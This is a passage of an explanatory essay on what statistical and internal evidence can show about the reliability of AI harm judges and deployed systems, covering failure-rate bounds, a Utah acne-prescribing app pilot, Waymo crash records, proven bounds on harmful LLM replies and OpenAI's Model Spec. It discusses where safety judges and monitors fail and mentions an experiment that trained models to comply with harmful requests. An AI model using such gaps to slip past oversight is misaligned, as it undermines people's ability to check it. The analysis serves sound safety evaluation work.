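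Evidence from inside a model can supplement accuracy scores. The experiments by Wang and colleagues show why a judge that scores 98% would fail on the next set of requests. Those by Zhao and colleagues can show where a mistake arises. If a model refuses a harmless question but its harmfulness score is low, the problem is probably in how it decides to refuse, and more examples of harmful requests might not help. Changing the model's internal numbers also gives better evidence of how it reached a verdict than its own explanation does.

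But Zhao and colleagues built the harmfulness direction from requests that people had already sorted into harmful and harmless, so it could include anything else that separates the two groups, such as whether people would disapprove or whether the request is about crime. The direction changes the model's answer to "could this cause harm?", but that doesn't rule this out, because a model that had only learned what people call harmful would answer the same way.

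Their training experiment comes closest to a test, since the harmfulness score stayed nearly the same while the models' behaviour changed. However, the new training taught the models to comply with harmful requests, not that those requests were harmless. A more direct test would train a judge on labels that are deliberately and consistently wrong about one subject where the facts are known, such as which household chemicals are dangerous to mix. Researchers could then check whether the judge's internal score matched the labels or the facts. This test wouldn't work for disputed harms, because nobody can independently say which labels are wrong.

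## Deployed systems: how much trust a track record can support

Once a system is in use, people can count its failures. If they find none, they can still calculate how high the true failure rate might be. Suppose the system fails in a share *p* of cases, and each case is independent of the others. The chance that it gets through *n* cases without failing is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

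(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For large *n* this is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Cases without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 3,000,000 | one in a million |

The first row means that a system with a failure rate above 3% would have less than a 1 in 20 chance of getting through 100 cases without a failure. The 3% limit applies only to the same mix of cases and the same version of the software. It also holds only if reviewers notice every failure. If they notice only half, the limit doubles to 6%.

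### Why testing can't establish very low rates

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) applied this kind of reasoning to systems such as aircraft controls. A typical requirement was at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a 10-hour flight. A system that just met it would run for an average of about 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years.

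Butler and Finelli examined whether engineers could save time by fixing each bug they find and extrapolating from the improvement. They used data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure rate had fallen from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% as its programmers removed bugs. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to meet the aircraft standard, and finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

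Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year by asking what a clean record predicts. Suppose every failure rate seems equally likely before testing. After *n* clean cases, the chance that the next *n* will also be clean is (*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 1), only slightly more than a half. To be nearly certain of a clean run much longer than the test, you need good reasons to trust the system before testing starts. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the levels of reliability that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest".

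Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs in use but can be tested quickly. If a system handles one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing could be enough. An AI system that judges harm seems to benefit from similar speed. At the 58 milliseconds per verdict reported for Jev-Guard, it could judge three million requests in two days.

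But somebody also has to decide whether each verdict is right. Butler and Finelli point out that this often takes longer than running the program. At 30 seconds each, checking three million verdicts would take one person about 12 years of full-time work. If that person made a mistake once in every 1,000 verdicts, the test would produce about 3,000 apparent failures even if the judge were perfect, so nobody could use it to show that the judge fails less than once in a million cases. Testing for missed harm takes even more requests, because only harmful ones count towards *n*. If 1% of requests are harmful, testers would need 300 million requests to include three million harmful ones.

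### Acne prescriptions in Utah

In October 2026, Utah began a one-year pilot in which an app from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to adults without a doctor's visit. The app scores the patient's acne from photographs, combines the score with a medical questionnaire and chooses a treatment. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes three stages of review. Physicians check the prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out, and those for the next 400 patients afterwards. From then on, a physician checks at least 10% of prescriptions each month.

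If physicians found no errors among the first 100 patients, that would support an upper limit of about 3% on the app's error rate. If they found none among all 500, the limit would fall to about 0.6%. Those limits would be useful for a mild skin treatment but far too high for a drug that could kill someone who shouldn't take it.

The pilot allows some disagreement between the app and the reviewing physicians. According to *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), an alert from the law firm Holland & Knight, Nolla can move to the next stage if the app agrees with the physicians at least 95% of the time and misses no "hard stops", meaning patients who don't qualify for the drug. If physicians disagreed with 5 of the first 100 prescriptions, the 95% upper confidence limit on the disagreement rate would be about 10%. Many of these disagreements may not matter, since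 two dermatologists could reasonably choose different creams for the same patient.

The hard-stop condition may rest on very few cases, although it sounds much stricter. Suppose that 5 of the first 100 patients are pregnant or have some other condition that rules out the drug, and the app catches all five. The upper limit on its miss rate is then 45%, because the relevant *n* is only 5. If it caught all 25 such patients among the first 500, the limit would still be 11%. The company also had evidence from before the launch. It had tested more than 10,000 cases, according to its medical adviser in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, and NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State* reports the company's figure of more than 96% agreement with doctors in internal tests. How much this evidence adds depends on how many of the test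 patients had a hard stop, which the overall agreement rate doesn't show.

The last stage of review is better at detecting common problems than rare ones. If the app writes 1,000 prescriptions a month and one contains a serious error, a physician who checks a random 10% has a one-in-ten chance of seeing it. Reports from patients may reveal more. The app asks them to check in weekly, and Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* notes that the company must report adverse events to the state within 24 hours.

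The short list of permitted drugs limits the harm the app can do. The app can prescribe only eight medicines, all applied to the skin. Nolla's chief executive says their most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, and some are already on sale without a prescription. The list leaves out isotretinoin, an acne drug taken by mouth that can cause severe birth defects. So even if the app chose badly for every patient, most of them would probably suffer no more than irritated skin and a wasted month. Confidence in this comes from what doctors already know about the drugs, not from the patient count, so it would be justified before the first patient signed up. A computer can also enforce the list exactly, without judging what is harmful.

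The list doesn't prevent every serious mistake. The app could mistake a rash caused by something else for acne, and the delay in proper treatment could do more harm than the cream. Some exclusions also depend on the patient's answers, and a patient may not know that she is pregnant. The head of the American Medical Association has said that AI tools shouldn't practise medicine on their own and that he doesn't think they can meet the standards this would require. Data from 500 acne patients can't easily answer that objection for prescribing in general, but the objection is less convincing against this pilot, because the worst likely outcomes are mild and a physician is available to patients throughout.

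### Driverless cars and the closed freeway

Like harm, safe driving has no complete definition, but people can count crashes. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, compared its cars with human drivers over more than 270 million miles in five American metropolitan areas, up to the end of June 2026. It found that its cars had 82% fewer crashes that caused injuries and 95% fewer that caused serious injuries or deaths. The 82% reduction amounts to 841 fewer crashes, which implies that Waymo's cars were in about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have been in about 1,025.

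Waymo has an interest in the result, so an outside comparison is valuable. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group, studied four of the cities and counted only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer of these per mile. The two figures measure different kinds of crash, so they don't conflict. The institute's president says the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", and the institute thinks the federal system for monitoring automated vehicles needs improvement.

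This is much better evidence than most judges of harm have. The outcomes are physical events that other people can check, and there are enough of them for a reliable average. But the record is too short to show by itself how often the rarest outcomes occur. American roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles driven. If nobody had died in 270 million miles of driverless travel, the 95% upper limit would be about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, barely below the national average.

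In November 2026 Fortune reported that California had barred Waymo's cars from freeways. Several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions, and it paused driverless freeway rides across the country. Its cars kept operating on city streets.

The average is very weak evidence of how a car would handle such a case. Suppose a car meets a confusing closure once every 10 million miles and always drives into it. This would have happened 27 times in 270 million miles. If three of those incidents had caused injuries, the total would have risen from about 185 to 188, and the improvement over human drivers would still round to 82%. The 24 incidents without injuries wouldn't affect this figure. A car can therefore be much safer than a human driver on average and still consistently fail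 at something a human driver would find easy.

The cars also share software, so if one misreads a closure, the next will probably misread it too, whereas human drivers' mistakes vary more. That breaks the assumption that cases are independent, and the cars can repeat a mistake many times before anyone corrects it. Restricting the cars on freeways while leaving them on city streets was therefore reasonable. The long record still supports trusting them on the streets where most of it comes from, but somebody has to decide which roads are similar enough for the record to apply, which is the generality problem in practice.

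### Proven bounds on harmful output

Waiting for failures isn't the only way to study rare ones. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, calculate limits on the probability that a language model will give a harmful reply to one particular prompt. A model writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each at random according to probabilities it has calculated. All its possible replies therefore form a tree, and the probability of any reply is the product of the probabilities along its branch. The method searches part of this tree:

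1. It starts with an empty reply and finds the most probable next tokens.
2. It scores each partial reply by its probability and by how closely the model's internal numbers point in a "harmful" direction. The researchers find this direction by comparing the averages for 64 harmful and 64 harmless replies.
3. It extends the partial reply with the highest score and asks a labeller, which may be a list of words, a trained classifier or a person, whether the result is harmful.
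4. If the labeller says yes, the method adds that branch's probability to a running total and stops extending it.

The total is a lower limit on the probability of a reply that the labeller labels as harmful, because each branch accounts for a separate part of that probability. If the "harmful" direction is a poor guide, the search will find fewer harmful replies, but the limit will still be valid.

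In one experiment, the researchers asked a small model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, for Python packages that could be used to hack a neighbour's Wi-Fi. Ordinary sampling found no harmful replies, so its lower limit on their probability was zero. The tree search proved that the probability was at least 4 in 100 million under one group of settings. The upper limit of about 9% came from sampling, as in the acne example, but with a two-sided formula that gives about 3.7/*n* when there are no failures. The true probability could be anywhere between these limits, and the upper limit is about two million times the lower one. The lower limit proves that the model can produce a harmful reply, but not that it rarely does.

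The labeller in this experiment marked a reply as harmful if it contained the name of any of three software tools. The search found one reply that warned that hacking someone's Wi-Fi is illegal and then listed Scapy, a common tool for working with network traffic. The same rule would flag "I won't recommend Scapy" and would miss a reply that explained how to break in with an unlisted tool. The mathematics is correct, but it limits the probability that a reply contains one of the three names, not the probability that it is harmful.

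A better labeller would reduce this problem but not remove it. Suppose testers sample enough replies to show that a classifier flags fewer than 1 in 10,000. If the classifier catches 80% of harmful replies, up to 1 in 8,000 replies could be harmful. If it catches only 1% of replies that help with fraud, up to 1 in 100 replies could do so. If the flagged share is at most *U* and the classifier catches a share *s* of harmful replies, the limit on harm is *U*/*s*. Testers can estimate *s* only by comparing the classifier's verdicts with those from another source, usually people.

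False alarms affect the lower limit instead. If the labeller wrongly flags replies that together have a probability of 4 in 100 million, those replies could account for the whole lower limit in the Wi-Fi experiment. The search may be especially likely to find such mistakes, since it looks for anything the labeller will flag. But it also produces the replies, so people can read them and discard the false alarms. They can't correct the upper limit this way, because the missed harm may be in replies that nobody sampled.

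Nazeri and colleagues also assume that once part of a reply is harmful, nothing added later can make it harmless. This assumption makes the search much faster, and it holds for a robot that has hit a wall, but it is less true of advice. A reply might quote a dangerous myth about treating burns and then explain why nobody should believe it. A careful reader would wait for the explanation before judging the reply, but under this assumption the reply would count as harmful as soon as it quoted the myth.

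Other researchers have tried to certify the labeller. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) gives an upper limit on a judge's error rate that holds with high probability, provided that the test cases are independent draws from a fixed mix of prompts and a fixed model's replies. If the developer changes that mix, for example by replacing the model that writes the replies, somebody has to recalculate the limit. Knowing only that a judge errs on at most 1% of replies also isn't enough to show, using that judge, that fewer than 1% of replies are harmful, because every error might be a harmful reply that it missed.

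### Judgement where instructions run out

Ordinary experience didn't produce the right behaviour on the closed freeway, and OpenAI's October 29, 2026 revision of its Model Spec addresses a similar problem for language models. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises the document around five values: being faithful to what people intend, minimising harm, being honest and transparent, supporting people's agency, and acting with care. OpenAI says it made the change because models are becoming smarter and taking more consequential actions, so they need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight.

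OpenAI is right that no set of instructions will cover everything, as Hart argued with his example of a rule against vehicles in the park. But a situation that the instructions don't cover is often missing from the track record too. A developer can count how often a model handles familiar requests well, and this may be some evidence of good judgement in general. It is weaker evidence about unfamiliar cases, where the developer relies on the model's judgement most.

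The revision still keeps some fixed limits. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi compared the two versions and found the red lines unchanged and the order of authority, which determines whose instructions take priority, much the same. His main new complaint is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model or a reader what to do when the values conflict. The five values often do conflict. For example, refusing to help an adult plan a dangerous solo climb would protect him but limit his agency.

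Thezvi also regrets that users can now override the instruction to control and communicate side effects. This probably matters little when the user understands the side effects, but it removes some protection when the user doesn't or when the side effects fall on someone else. CNA reports that, according to OpenAI, its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Model Spec, and the company is exploring training methods to help them absorb its principles. The Model Spec is therefore evidence of how OpenAI wants its models to behave, and anyone deciding whether to trust a model would still need evidence of its actual behavior.

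### What makes a record worth more

The same number of clean cases can justify a lot of trust in one system and very little in another. The acne app, the taxis and a general chatbot differ in several ways that affect this:

| | Acne app | Driverless taxi | General chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Eight medicines for mild to moderate acne | Driving in certain cities | Almost any request |
| Are bad outcomes visible? | Usually, through check-ins | Crashes are, near misses less so | Often not, because the user leaves |
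| Can people undo the errors? | Mostly | Not a serious injury | Depends on the request |
| What happens when it is unsure? | A doctor takes over | The car may stop, which can be dangerous | It can refuse or ask a question |
| Human review | Every case at first, then a sample | Mainly after incidents | Practical for a small share |

A narrow scope makes past cases more like future ones, so the 3/*n* limit is more likely to apply to the next case. It also makes each kind of case easier to test. Testers may see most of the common skin types and medical histories in 500 acne patients, but 500 chatbot requests would show them only a tiny part of what people ask.

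Visible outcomes matter even more, because nobody can count failures they can't see. A driver who hits a wall knows it at once. If a chatbot gives someone bad advice about a medicine, the company may never learn that the person followed it. The chatbot's record will then look clean whether or not its advice was good, even with a larger sample.

A track record doesn't have to be as strong when errors can be reversed. If a cream irritates a patient's skin, she can stop using it, and the company can change the app before many others have the same problem. The state can also adjust the program's scope. After Utah's medical licensing board objected to an earlier pilot, in which a different company's AI renews prescriptions, the state kept the program but removed two drugs from its list. When a single failure could kill thousands of people, correcting failures after they happen isn't acceptable.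 The failure rate has to be extremely low from the start, and Butler and Finelli showed that testing can't establish a rate that low.

Abstention helps if the system knows which cases it is likely to get wrong. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) gives the smallest share of cases that a system must decline to reach a target error rate. For verdicts that are simply right or wrong, it is

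(current error rate − target) / (1 − target).

To get from a 5% error rate to 1%, a system must decline at least 4% of cases, and 4% is enough only if it would have got all of them wrong. A system that declined cases at random would still be wrong on 5% of the rest, however many it declined. The acne app refers uncertain cases to a doctor, which is useful as long as those are the cases it would otherwise get wrong. The cars that drove into the closure could presumably have stopped, but they would first have had to detect that something was wrong.

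Human review can catch errors that the system doesn't recognise, but physicians who see the app's prescription before forming their own opinion may accept a mistake they wouldn't have made themselves. The recorded agreement would then make the app look more reliable than it is, which could lead to looser review. Utah could check for this by having some physicians choose a treatment before they see the app's choice.
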